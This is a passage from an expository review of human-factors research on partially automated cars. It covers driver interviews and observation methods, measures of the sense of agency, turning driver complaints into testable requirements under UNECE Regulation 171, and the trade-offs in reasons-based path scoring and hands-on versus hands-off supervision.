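In the propositions that accompany his thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) concludes from this pattern that the only way to keep people feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews support a weaker claim. Drivers used Autopilot largely on motorways and FSD Beta largely in towns, so the road may explain part of the difference in vigilance. Some of those who relaxed still said that the car was their responsibility, even though they were no longer watching.

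### Feeling safe when the car does the wrong thing

A year earlier, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed the same interviews by different criteria in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They checked whether the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes and kept in lane as the driver expected, then noted whether the driver called the experience safe or unsafe.

In 41 passages, the car met the driver's expectations and the driver felt safe. In 37, it did not, and the driver felt unsafe. In the remaining 13, the driver felt safe even though the car did not do what they expected. These 13, seven of which concerned braking, make up roughly a quarter of the 50 passages about unmet expectations. Trust followed expectations more closely, but in two passages drivers trusted the car's braking even though it had not done what they wanted.

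Drivers explained this mostly by how easily they could step in. One owner felt "very safe" because he or she nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. That confidence may be misplaced. In a simulator study by Paula and colleagues, cited in a later paper by Suryana and colleagues, 78% of drivers could not override phantom braking, where the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The study involved different cars and drivers, so the owner may be right about his or her own Tesla. But a team that recorded only "feels very safe" would have missed that this feeling depended on an untested ability to override the braking.

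Some of the 13 may also not be failures. One driver liked that the car keeps its indicator on through the whole lane change, whereas people often let it blink only a couple of times. The researchers counted this as an unmet expectation, but it could just as well be a pleasant surprise.

The two analyses reached seemingly contradictory results using different definitions of failure. One found no driver content with a failing feature, while the other found 13 passages where drivers felt safe despite unmet expectations. The 2025 paper compared safety features with Tesla's description, and the 2024 paper compared ordinary driving with what the driver wanted. A team should therefore decide whose expectations define failure before coding transcripts.

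### Watching people drive

On a ride-along, a researcher sits in the passenger seat during an ordinary trip and asks about things as they happen. This is a good way to learn how driving fits around the school run and calls from work, but few people will pick up a phone next to someone taking notes. Cameras left in the car for weeks are less intrusive, and in the Boston trial they recorded drivers eating and handling phones. However, researchers can't find out what the drivers were thinking unless they go back and ask them soon afterwards.

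In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) put 16 people in a modified Volvo on a motorway-like road in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, and the researchers explained beforehand that Level 2 required hands on the wheel. Cameras still recorded five of the 16 drivers taking their hands off in Level 2, 11 times in total.

The pictures alone are consistent with at least three explanations. The drivers may have misunderstood the instructions, they may have believed that they were in Level 3, or they may have been testing the car, which seems likely in the two cases where their hands hovered beside the wheel. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. The researchers had also asked participants to think aloud, and their comments sometimes made the reason clear. Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level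 3, where they didn't need to, and one of them said, "I am trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems."

The Level 3 system in that Volvo was simulated. When a participant switched it on, a driver concealed in the back seat took over, while a second hidden person operated the displays. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets a team try out an idea in real traffic before engineers have built it. The Gothenburg study needed three staff to study one participant, and each 20-minute leg of the route provided only about eight minutes of automated driving.

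In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) seated participants in the back of a Renault, at a dummy steering wheel and in front of a screen with a live view of the road, while a professional drove from the front. The participants were eight people who train Dutch driving examiners, and they talked aloud as they rode through traffic jams for 73 minutes on average. Two more took part, but their sound recordings failed.

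The running commentary recorded thoughts that reaction times alone would not show and that an interview a week later might well have missed. When the car asked the assessors to take over, they immediately wanted to know why. One described searching for the cause and wondering, "What am I doing wrong?" They also took control 43 times without being asked, often because they thought the car was holding up traffic or leaving an awkward gap.

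The assessors kept watching the road throughout, although the simulated system allowed them to stop. Ordinary owners can't be expected to do the same, because the assessors check mirrors for a living, and one of them attributed his alertness to that. They also had to keep talking about the traffic, which makes it difficult to daydream. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that the staff who triggered the takeover requests did so in noticeably different ways. The researchers used an AI model to sort the transcripts into themes, then checked the quotations against the recordings. Other models found similar themes but divided the material into four to eight of them, so the number of themes means little.

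Hidden drivers have another limit for anyone designing a Level 2 car. They must put everyone's safety first, so they can't steer towards a motorcycle to see whether the participant notices. Silent failures have to be staged in a simulator or on a test track. Participants who spend an hour with a careful professional also come to believe that the "automation" is excellent, though the finished product may not drive as well.

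### Fourteen people in a car that went nowhere

Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017) combined video with interviews in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, a study at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley. They placed 14 people, one at a time, in a real car that had no engine and was surrounded by screens. The car appeared to drive them to a meeting while they worked on laptops or phones. On each of two short trips, it stopped at roadworks or an accident, and a remote human supervisor could plot a way round. Participants could take over at any time. The researchers collected about seven hours of video and seven of interviews. They analysed both as anthropologists would, to learn what participants thought was going on, and did not measure reaction times.

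The car in this study was far more automated than a Level 2 car, so the results are less useful for understanding how people supervise a car minute by minute than for understanding why they take control or leave it alone. No participant took over except near an obstacle. In interviews, participants gave reasons for this other than the trust their behavior suggested on video. One person felt awkward about taking away the supervisor's job and wasn't sure whether intervening was allowed, since "somebody else is in charge of my car". An intern could clearly see how to get past but didn't want to bother a busy operator. Another participant, tired of waiting, touched the wheel just as the supervisor's instructions arrived. Several had forgotten that there was a supervisor.

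Participants also linked responsibility to who else was in the car. Several would sooner trust the system with their own safety than with that of friends or family, and one said he would switch it off if his partner were on board. Stayton and colleagues conclude that people experience responsibility as being in command and accountable, and that a low accident rate does not replace this. Coeckelbergh had made a similar argument from philosophy a year earlier, but these participants felt responsible first to the passengers beside them.

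Nissan's participants were its own staff, interns and visitors, and they knew they could not be hurt. Their jobs shaped what they believed. One intern, who worked on collecting data from connected cars, assumed the supervisor could see through the sensors of several vehicles at once, and trusted the supervisor more than himself. A study of 14 such people can suggest why a driver might hesitate, but not how common each reason is.

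### Measuring the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask drivers, for instance with a scale from "the car did that" to "I did that". A short questionnaire after each drive can include this question along with others about trust and safety. George and colleagues surveyed their simulator drivers after each trial and matched the answers with data from the car. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control, which is a good reason never to use drivers' feeling of control as a substitute for measuring their reactions.

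Psychologists have looked for a measure that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves, and the best known is intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to perceive the two as closer together than they were. The effect is weaker or absent when the movement isn't their own. An experimenter can therefore compare time estimates:

binding = estimated interval without a voluntary action − estimated interval with one

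Suppose the real gap is 250 milliseconds, and a driver estimates it at 240 when a machine presses the button and 190 when she presses it herself. The binding is the difference between her estimates, 50 milliseconds. A larger difference is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) moved this test from a simple laboratory task to a flight simulator. According to the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants saw a warning that two aircraft were in conflict, chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. They then estimated the time between the button press and a message that the manoeuvre had succeeded. The experimenters varied how much of this procedure was automated, using four levels. The more the machine did, the longer the interval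 seemed, which means that binding grew weaker. The binding measures were also related to participants' reports of their own agency.

More recent work makes it hard to treat binding as an indirect measure of how much control people feel. *Working with an online artificial partner* (2026) found in two online experiments that people who believed an artificial agent might also act in their task reported less control but showed stronger binding. If both measured the same thing, binding should have weakened too. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), who studied people interacting with robots and computers, conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the link between movement and result is. That would still be useful to know about a car, since drivers are better off when they can predict what pressing the lane-change button will do, but predicting a lane change is different from feeling responsible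 for it.

Binding has a more practical problem in a Level 2 car. It requires an action followed a fraction of a second later by an effect, but a supervising driver may do nothing for ten minutes. Binding can't be measured during those periods, which are exactly when it is doubtful whether the driver feels in control. It would also be unwise to ask a driver in traffic to estimate milliseconds. The test belongs in a simulator, where it can compare versions of a specific control, such as a button or an indicator stalk.

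Research on agency and automation in 2025 and 2026 has often used ratings. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) varied how much a machine did in one experiment and how reliable it was in another. Both changes affected how people rated their own agency, and those ratings statistically accounted for part of the effect on risk-taking. This makes agency worth measuring for safety as well as comfort, although the experimenters changed the automation and only measured the feeling of agency, so something else that changed with that feeling could be responsible for that part of the effect. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) used a driving simulator to study how passing control between car and driver affects 33 participants' agency, perceived danger, trust and agreement with the car's decisions to hand over. These are worth measuring separately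 because a driver can agree with a decision without feeling that she made it.

A high agency score is not a goal in itself, since a car with no automation would presumably score very well. The introduction to *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* points out that as assistance becomes more advanced, drivers face a choice between feeling in control and driving more safely.

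### Correcting for faulty memories and keen owners

The main objections to this evidence are that people report their own attention unreliably and that volunteers are unusual. Both apply to the Tesla interviews. Nordhoff found her participants through Tesla forums and social media, and then through their acquaintances. Tesla had already chosen the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, and had told them that it would use data from their cars to decide whether they could stay in the programme. All the participants were active users, so the interviews left out people who had tried the system and given it up.

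Interviews with fans of the car probably make the car and its drivers look better than they are, so unflattering answers deserve extra weight. A fan who admits on camera to jiggling the wheel to silence a prompt has little reason to invent it. That admission is much more informative than a fan's claim to be fully alert at all times.

It is better to ask drivers about one occasion than about their general habits. The Tesla owners were answering questions such as "Are you typically fully attentive and alert at all times?", which repeats the official rule and encourages people to say that they follow it. A researcher could instead ask where their hands were when the car last prompted them to hold the wheel, and what they were looking at. If the car keeps a log, the researcher can ring the driver within a day of a sudden takeover, play back the video and ask what she thought was happening. If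 she remembers watching the road but the video shows her reading a message, the team has learned something about her experience that neither her memory nor the video would have shown alone. Suryana similarly finds in his thesis that data from the car can capture parts of tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone, because it depends on what people understand and accept.

Someone must also check how the researchers code their data. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their coding involved personal judgement and recommend that future studies compare several coders. Kim and colleagues did this for their interviews and reached an agreement of 0.917, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

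A team can recruit drivers from registration records, rental firms or dealers' customer lists, and set quotas for people who share the car, people who never read about it online and people who have stopped using the automation. If enthusiasts are still overrepresented, the team can reweight the answers to match their share of owners. Suppose enthusiasts make up 80% of those interviewed but only 30% of owners, and 20% of enthusiasts and 50% of other owners have been unsure whether the system was on. The unweighted estimate of owners who have been unsure would be 26%, and the reweighted estimate would be 41%.

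- Unweighted: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%
- Weighted to match owners: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%

Interviewing a small sample of drivers can reveal problems but can't reliably show how common they are. If a problem affects a share *p* of drivers, and everyone affected would mention it, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people brings it up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a problem that affects one driver in ten, that chance is 57% with eight participants and 81% with 16. With 99 participants, even a problem that affects three drivers in a hundred has a 95% chance of coming up. These figures are optimistic for a group of volunteers, and no formula or weighting can supply the views of people who weren't interviewed, such as drivers who stopped using the system after one bad fright.

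## Turning drivers' experience into written requirements

When a driver complains after a test drive that "the wheel fought me," the engineers don't yet know what, if anything, to fix. The steering motor may have pushed too hard or for too long, or it may have correctly resisted a driver who was drifting out of her lane. A requirement has to state the car's required behavior precisely enough for someone to test it. A team can turn a complaint into a requirement in six steps.

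1. Record what the driver said in her own words, along with the software version and the car's data from that moment.
2. Find the need behind it by asking what she was trying to do and what got in her way.
3. Write a requirement that would meet the need, including the conditions under which it applies.
4. Choose a measure and a threshold, and note where the threshold came from.
5. Name the test and decide what counts as failing it.
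6. Link the requirement back to the statement, so that anyone who wants to change the number can find out whom it protects.

Teams are probably most tempted to skip identifying the need behind a complaint, because drivers often phrase the complaint as a solution ("make the wheel lighter") that engineers can start on at once.

### "The wheel fought me"

Suppose a car is steering itself at 50 km/h on a two-lane road when it moves towards the centre line with a motorcycle approaching. The driver steers back, but the log shows that the motor kept pushing the other way for 0.9 seconds. When a researcher rings her the next day, she says she wasn't sure she could overpower it. She needs the car to give way in time when she steers. If the log had shown her drifting towards the motorcycle and the car steering her back, the same complaint would have suggested that she needed to know why the wheel moved.

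The requirement has to limit both force and time, because a motor might yield to a light touch but take a full second to do so. The figures that follow are illustrative, except for the legal limit and the two response times.

The original 2024 text of UNECE Regulation 171 limits the steering force needed to override a Level 2 car to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Some drivers may need a lower limit. Suppose a design team finds that nine in ten drivers can quickly apply 30 N with one hand, while an arm resting on the wheel can accidentally exert up to 12 N. An override threshold of 25 N would fall between the two with some margin.

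For the time limit, the team works backwards from the moment when a correction would come too late:

time for the car to yield = time available − time to respond − time to steer back

If the driver has 2.5 seconds and needs 0.7 of them to steer back, the time left for the steering motor to yield depends on how fast she responds. Horrey and Wickens's drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond after a short glance away from the road, which leaves the motor 0.3 seconds. After a long glance they took 2 seconds, which puts the total 0.2 seconds over the limit even if the motor yields instantly. Drivers who have looked away for long therefore need some other protection, such as a car that moves sideways more slowly or reacts sooner to the glance itself. A real team would also measure its own drivers and plan for the slower ones instead of the average.

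| Part of the record | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Statement | "The wheel fought me", with the log and video of the event |
| Need | When the driver steers, the car gives way soon enough for her to avoid a collision |
| Requirement | When the driver applies 25 N or more against the automation at the wheel rim, its opposing force shall fall below 3 N within 0.3 seconds and stay there for as long as she keeps steering |
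| Measure | Force at the rim and time since the driver's force reached 25 N |
| Test | A steering robot applies 25 N across the full speed range, and every run must pass. Then 59 drivers each correct an unannounced swerve in a simulator, and all must succeed |
| Link | Statement number, researcher's notes, the strength measurements and the name of the requirement's owner |

The test uses 59 drivers because if only 95% of drivers could make the correction, the chance of 59 randomly chosen drivers all succeeding would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If all 59 succeed, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar drivers can make the correction.

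### A wish the team must refuse

Another driver asks for fewer reminders to hold the wheel and watch the road. UNECE rules prevent designers from meeting this request by letting drivers take their hands or eyes away for longer. Above 10 km/h, the car must remind the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off at the latest, or 10 if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. It must remind the driver to watch the road after 5 seconds of looking elsewhere. The regulation does not bind cars sold in the United States, but the reason for refusing longer gaps applies there too, since a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 139 metres in 5 seconds.

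There may still be a real need behind the request. The mistaken warnings in the IIHS trial, which Tesla drivers got while they had a hand on the wheel, work out to about 16 per 100 miles. A driver who finds most of her warnings pointless may be right. The team could require no more than one mistaken warning per 100 miles, again an illustrative figure, and check this against cabin video. It would also need to require that the car still warns on time in every test where the driver's hands are off the wheel. Otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to use a sensor that rarely detects when hands are off the wheel.

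The record should also include any refusal to make a change drivers requested, and the reason for it. A new team that finds 200 complaints about warnings and no answer to them will be inclined to give drivers what they asked for. Drivers are good at reporting what happened and how it felt, but much less reliable at judging whether a change would be safe. For example, a driver who has missed a hazard experiences the warning about her inattention as an interruption, because she doesn't know what she missed.

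### What "shall" commits a carmaker to

Some needs are easier to test than others, and UNECE marks the difference by using three wordings.

| Wording | What it means | Example from Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| "The system shall…" | The car must always comply, including in every relevant test | Overriding the steering takes no more than 50 N |
| "The system shall aim to…" | The car should generally comply, but circumstances may make this impossible or inappropriate | After detecting a risk of collision, avoid it or make it less severe |
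| "The system shall be designed to…" | Performance is hard to test directly, so assessors examine the design, for instance its control strategies | Keep the driver engaged, and keep the car's actions controllable given the driver's reaction time |

The distinction is reasonable, since nobody can test every situation in which a driver might have to correct the car. But the two things a supervising driver most depends on, staying engaged and being able to intervene, fall under the wording that assessors verify mainly by examining the design. An assessor could accept that a control strategy allows for reaction time without knowing how many drivers would react in time. UNECE narrows this gap by also requiring track tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in use.

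A carmaker can narrow it further by writing at least one testable "shall" under each "shall be designed to". The 0.3-second limit does this for controllability. An "aim to" clause also needs a number, such as how often the car may brake unnecessarily in 10,000 kilometres, because without one almost any performance will satisfy the clause.

The regulation does not always follow its own scheme. It uses a plain "shall" to require that the car's messages be unambiguous and not lead to confusion, although no test could show that drivers will never be confused. A team would have to replace that requirement with something it can check, for example that 95% of drivers can say within two seconds whether they or the car are steering.

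### How carmakers lose the reasons behind a design

Carmakers traditionally wrote requirements of this kind before development began. Many now use agile methods, in which small teams build software in short cycles, make their own decisions and keep few documents. For *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, Pir Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2023) interviewed ten people from the Swedish car industry and two leading academics about how agile teams handle knowledge of human factors, meaning what people can and cannot do. They then checked their conclusions with 28 experts at a workshop.

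They found that agile teams and human-factors specialists both judge a product by how it works in use, and that frequent trials suit both. But a team may choose a design because of a study of drivers, then keep only the working software. By the next cycle the reason for the design is lost, and engineers may repeat the study or undo the design without realising what it was for. In the steering example, an engineer might raise the threshold from 25 N to 40 N to stop drivers' knees from switching off the automation. The car would still be legal, but drivers who could manage only 30 N would no longer be able to override the automation.

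Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) examined the practical obstacles in a further analysis of the industry interviews, *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*. There are too few specialists. One company tried putting a driver-interface expert in every team, but "that did not scale". Most interviewees reported little or no direct contact between human-factors experts and the engineers who develop the automation, and said that companies used the experts mainly for displays and controls. Experiments with people were too slow and expensive for short development cycles. Broad aims, such as never surprising other road users, were also hard to manage. The two papers share their industry interviews, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

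For a third paper, *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2024), Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals from 12 companies around the world. They asked the interviewees about eight recommendations from the literature on managing requirements and sorted the answers into supporting, neutral and rejecting.

| Recommendation for human-factors requirements | How the 13 responded |
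|---|---|
| Give them a clear owner | Mostly support, some neutral |
| Put human-factors expertise in key roles, such as the person who sets a team's priorities | Mostly support or neutral, two against |
| Give them a clear structure | 4 support, 8 neutral |
| Trace each one to its origin and to the finished product | Divided |
| Break them down into levels, from the whole car to its parts | Divided, two against |
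| Manage them through the whole development cycle | 7 support, 5 neutral |
| Define how the work on them relates to other work | 3 support, 8 neutral |
| Plan regular reviews | 7 support, 5 neutral |

Interviewees' disagreement over tracing challenges the last step of the procedure. One called traceability "more or less only for reporting, not useful for developing", and another said their organisation had none. The complaint seems fair when developers fill in links for managers to count. A link from "25 N" to a video of a driver struggling with the wheel could be more useful, but only if developers open it. The first interviewee also said that in automated driving a team can't break requirements down at the start, because it doesn't yet know what the sensors will be able to see. That is a good reason to treat early thresholds as provisional, which makes it more important to know where they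 came from.

These are the opinions of the professionals who agreed to be interviewed, about a third of the 39 invited. Nobody compared the resulting cars, so the interviews show which practices these professionals find helpful, but not whether those practices make drivers safer.

*Bridging Worlds*, Pir Muhammad's doctoral thesis (2025), brings the proposed remedies together. Development teams would run their own small experiments, with the scarce specialists as advisers, and work from checklists of basic human-factors knowledge. They would list open questions alongside the features they still have to build. An entry might be "find out whether drivers over 75 can override the steering at 25 N". They would write requirements as they develop the software and link each design decision to the knowledge behind it.

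She also asked whether human-factors studies could be part of the continuous experiments that software companies run on their users. Interviews with eight specialists suggested that this would not be enough, because studies of people take longer and involve recruiting participants and protecting their personal data. Respondents to her survey thought specialists would have the most effect on the product in user-experience teams and in the teams that specify whole features.

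*The use of AI in AV human-factors research* (Berger, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests an order for introducing such changes. A company first agrees on what kinds of requirement it has and what to call them, then on who is responsible for each, and finally on when in the cycle people write and review them. Among these measures, naming an owner for each requirement has some of the clearest support from the interviews and takes little effort. If one person has to approve any change to the 25 N threshold, the engineer with the knee problem will at least have to ask that person before changing it.

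### Users who need different things

A single steering force threshold worked because even the weakest drivers could apply more force than a resting arm does. If they had managed only 10 N, no threshold would have worked for everyone. A compromise at 11 N would have failed both the weak drivers and those with heavy arms. The team would then have had to measure something else, such as how suddenly the force rises.

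Preferences often conflict too. Pir Muhammad and colleagues give the example of automatic collision avoidance, which prevents more crashes if it intervenes early but annoys drivers who saw no need for it. They also mention a car that moves to the edge of its lane when a truck approaches, to make the people inside more comfortable. If there is a cyclist at that edge, the move makes things worse for the cyclist. A study of the car's owners would miss this, so the team has to seek out cyclists' experiences as well.

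A team can handle such conflicts by writing firm limits for anything that might injure someone and letting drivers choose within them. Counting complaints or averaging wishes instead would be a mistake. Under these limits, a driver may ask for a longer gap to the car ahead, but not for a closer pass of a cyclist. Many decisions still remain in which every option is reasonably safe but someone is worse off whatever the car does.

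### Scoring paths by people's reasons

Suryana proposes in his thesis that software could make these trade-offs explicit. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) had already described the method, which puts into practice the tracking condition of meaningful human control. The car's planning software produces several possible paths, and a separate module scores each one by how well it serves the people affected.

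The test case is based on a real incident in which a Tesla on FSD Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, while a human driver overtook. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The simulation includes one reason for each of three people: a policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car close behind for long.

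At each moment, every reason gets a score *f* between 0 and 1. A fully satisfied reason scores 1, and the score shrinks as things get worse:

- Policymaker: *f* = e^(−0.2 × metres on the wrong side of the centreline)
- Driver: *f* = e^(−0.2 × seconds of waiting beyond her patience)
- Cyclist: *f* = e^(−0.2 × metres too close) × e^(−0.2 × seconds followed for too long)

The software averages *f* over the whole path to get a score *F* for each reason. A person with several reasons gets a weighted average of them, using weights α that add up to 1. The software then combines the people, using weights *w* that also add up to 1, multiplies by a balance factor *B*, and picks the path with the highest total:

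Sᵢ = αᵢ₁Fᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂Fᵢ₂ + …

S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ)

The balance factor is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. If equal weights are the ideal, it simplifies to:

B = (1 − √Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)²) × n × (the smallest wᵢ)

It equals 1 when everyone counts equally and 0 when somebody doesn't count at all. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 the formula gives 0.40, although both the paper and the thesis state 0.487.)

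Here is a small example with invented scores. The last two columns show the weighted totals before the balance factor.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | All count equally | Cyclist counts half, others a quarter each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | **0.833** | 0.800 |
| Pass wide | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.817 | **0.825** |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.650 |

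The car passes close when the weights are equal and wide when the cyclist's weight is high enough. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, the car switches when the cyclist's weight reaches 0.40, so a change from 0.39 to 0.41 produces a different manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues found similar jumps in their simulation, which they present as a reason to choose weights carefully and openly. The method has the advantage of letting anyone see whose reasons were outweighed. The researchers suggest that regulators could inspect the scores without the maker's source code.

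The balance factor *B* can't change how the paths rank, because for any given set of weights it multiplies every path's total by the same number. In the last column, *B* is about 0.60, which lowers the three totals to 0.48, 0.49 and 0.39 but leaves their order unchanged. *B* can alert a designer to a lopsided set of weights, but it doesn't help a cyclist given a weight of 0.01 on the road.

More troubling, with equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest of the four simulated paths and staying behind scored lowest. The formulas help explain this. Averaging over time gives brief danger little weight, so a cyclist's score of 0.1 for one second and 1 for the next nine averages 0.91. The constant of 0.2 also makes one metre on the wrong side of the road count the same as one second of lost patience, without evidence that anyone values them equally. The penalty for closeness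 can also be mild. If the safe distance is 2 metres, that part of the cyclist's score is still 0.67 when the actual distance is zero, though with a safe distance of 10 metres it would be 0.14.

Scoring each path by its worst moment instead of its average would help, and Suryana allows for other ways of combining the moments. A firm minimum distance would be better still. The software would first discard every path that breaks a safety limit and score only the rest. Legal limits could work the same way. In a Level 2 car, they would rule out the winning path in this example before scoring, because UNECE forbids such systems to change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

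The car can also use the same scores to decide when to reconsider. In the simulation from *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the car followed the cyclist until, at 11.5 seconds, the driver's score for saving time fell below 0.7. The software then planned an overtake, and the car reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's score dropped when the car crossed into the other lane. The driver's impatience therefore triggered a manoeuvre against the traffic rules, at a threshold the designers had chosen.

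Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to set the weights, that a police officer may see a traffic rule as kept or broken with nothing in between, and that one car and one cyclist are far simpler than real traffic. The thesis also reports interviews in which experts in automated driving said that reasons depend on context and that several often apply at once, whereas the simulation gives each person only one.

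Another limit of a partly automated car is that its software can score a path only against the road users it has detected, so a motorcyclist the sensors miss doesn't affect any path's score.

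## Choosing how much of the driving to leave to the driver

When the sensors miss a motorcyclist, the driver has to respond, and how well she does depends partly on what she was doing a moment earlier. She may have been steering, holding a wheel that turns by itself, watching with her hands in her lap, or reading. The design team decides which of these the car allows and whether the car may start a manoeuvre she didn't ask for.

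| Arrangement | What the driver still does | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car corrects only in danger (Level 0) | Steers, brakes, watches and decides | Driving keeps her looking at the road and in practice | The car overlooks some hazards and sometimes brakes for nothing |
| Hands on, eyes on (Level 2) | Holds the wheel and watches | Her hands are in place when the car errs | She rests a hand on the wheel and thinks of something else |
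| Hands off, eyes on (Level 2) | Watches | Long motorway trips are more comfortable | She has nothing to do, and her hands have further to go |
| The car starts manoeuvres (Level 2) | Watches, and stops any manoeuvre that looks wrong | She gives fewer commands, and the car may see a gap first | She has seconds to judge a decision she didn't make |
| Eyes off until called back (Level 3) | Nothing until the car asks, then drives | She gets her time back | The car must recognise its own limits, so it works in few places |

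Car-started manoeuvres can go with either hands-on or hands-off driving, so a carmaker chooses them separately.

### A driver whom the car corrects

*Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023) describes the systems that intervene only briefly. Emergency braking detects an imminent collision, warns the driver and applies the brakes. Emergency steering swerves to avoid a crash or make it less severe. Lane departure avoidance turns the wheel when the car drifts towards a line, but its control over the steering is so limited that the car can end up bouncing from one side of the lane to the other. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to have a system that warns of a lane departure and corrects it.

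This arrangement reverses the roles of partial automation. The person does the continuous work, and the machine waits for the rare event without getting bored. Suppose that a driver steering by hand misses 1% of hazards and that emergency braking misses 20% of the ones she missed. Suppose also that a Level 2 car misses 1% of hazards, and that its supervisor misses half of those. (All these figures are invented.)

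- Driver first, car as backup: 1% × 20% = 0.2% of hazards missed by both
- Car first, driver as backup: 1% × 50% = 0.5% of hazards missed by both

The Level 2 car would have to miss no more than 0.4% of hazards to be equally safe, and fewer still if its better record led the supervisor to look up less often. This calculation leaves out the Level 2 car's own emergency braking, which is roughly fair if that braking uses the same cameras and misses the same hazards. Nobody knows the real figures, and a very good Level 2 system could be safer. But the system has to be considerably better than a human driver before it and its supervisor together are as safe as a human driver with a good backup.

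### Hands on or hands off

A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is paying attention, as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS trial showed. Carmakers that allow hands-off driving watch the driver's eyes with a camera instead. BMW won approval for such a system in Europe in 2025. According to S&P Global's *BMW's iX3 will feature new driver-assistance tech* (2025), drivers may let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they stay attentive.

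Carsten and colleagues reviewed the research on hands-on and hands-off Level 2 assistance for the UK Department for Transport and interviewed companies that make driver-monitoring systems. They concluded that drivers are less attentive with hands-on assistance than when driving by hand, and even less attentive with hands-off assistance. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because the actions available to people guide where they look.

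Carsten and colleagues were cautious about their review's conclusion. In 2023 only North Americans could buy hands-off systems, and British drivers are generally much less likely than North Americans to do other things at the wheel. They also doubted whether the monitoring systems of the time could reliably detect inattention. Comparing cars on the road is also difficult because hands-off cars tend to have eye-tracking cameras, while many older hands-on cars only sense force on the wheel. A fair test would give the same drivers the same camera and change only the rule about hands. Until somebody runs one, the evidence favours hands-on driving, but we don't know by how much.

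Drivers who are meant to supervise a hands-off system can fall asleep instead. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked the federal road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos show that the car doesn't always intervene in time, but not how often this happens, because people don't film drivers who stay awake. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international federation of motoring organisations (FIA), warns of another risk, that people can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones.

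### Manoeuvres the car starts itself

According to Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, Regulation 171 requires a car that starts a lane change itself to warn the driver for at least three seconds before it moves sideways. The driver must be able to refuse. At 100 km/h the car travels about 83 metres in three seconds. An attentive driver has probably checked her mirrors already, but a driver who hasn't must find out what the car is about to do, look behind, judge how fast a motorcycle is approaching and decide whether to refuse.

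BMW's system asks the driver to confirm a lane change with a glance. A car could instead change lanes unless the driver vetoes it. The two designs feel similar when the driver is attentive, but if she is daydreaming, only the car that needs confirmation stays in its lane. A team that expects lapses of attention should prefer confirmation, at least where a mistake could put the car in front of a motorcycle.

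The law also treats the two kinds of manoeuvre differently. UNECE requires a system that starts a manoeuvre itself to be designed to follow national traffic rules. If the driver starts it, the car only assists her and need not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. She remains responsible in both cases. UNECE accepts that a system may not be able to comply fully because traffic rules vary so much between countries, and relies on the driver's involvement where the system falls short. She therefore has to catch illegal manoeuvres as well as dangerous ones, including those the car starts.

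### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

A safety benefit could justify some loss of attention, if carmakers could show one. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, quotes Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB. When closing the investigation into two fatal BlueCruise crashes, she said of the whole industry, "These systems function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements."

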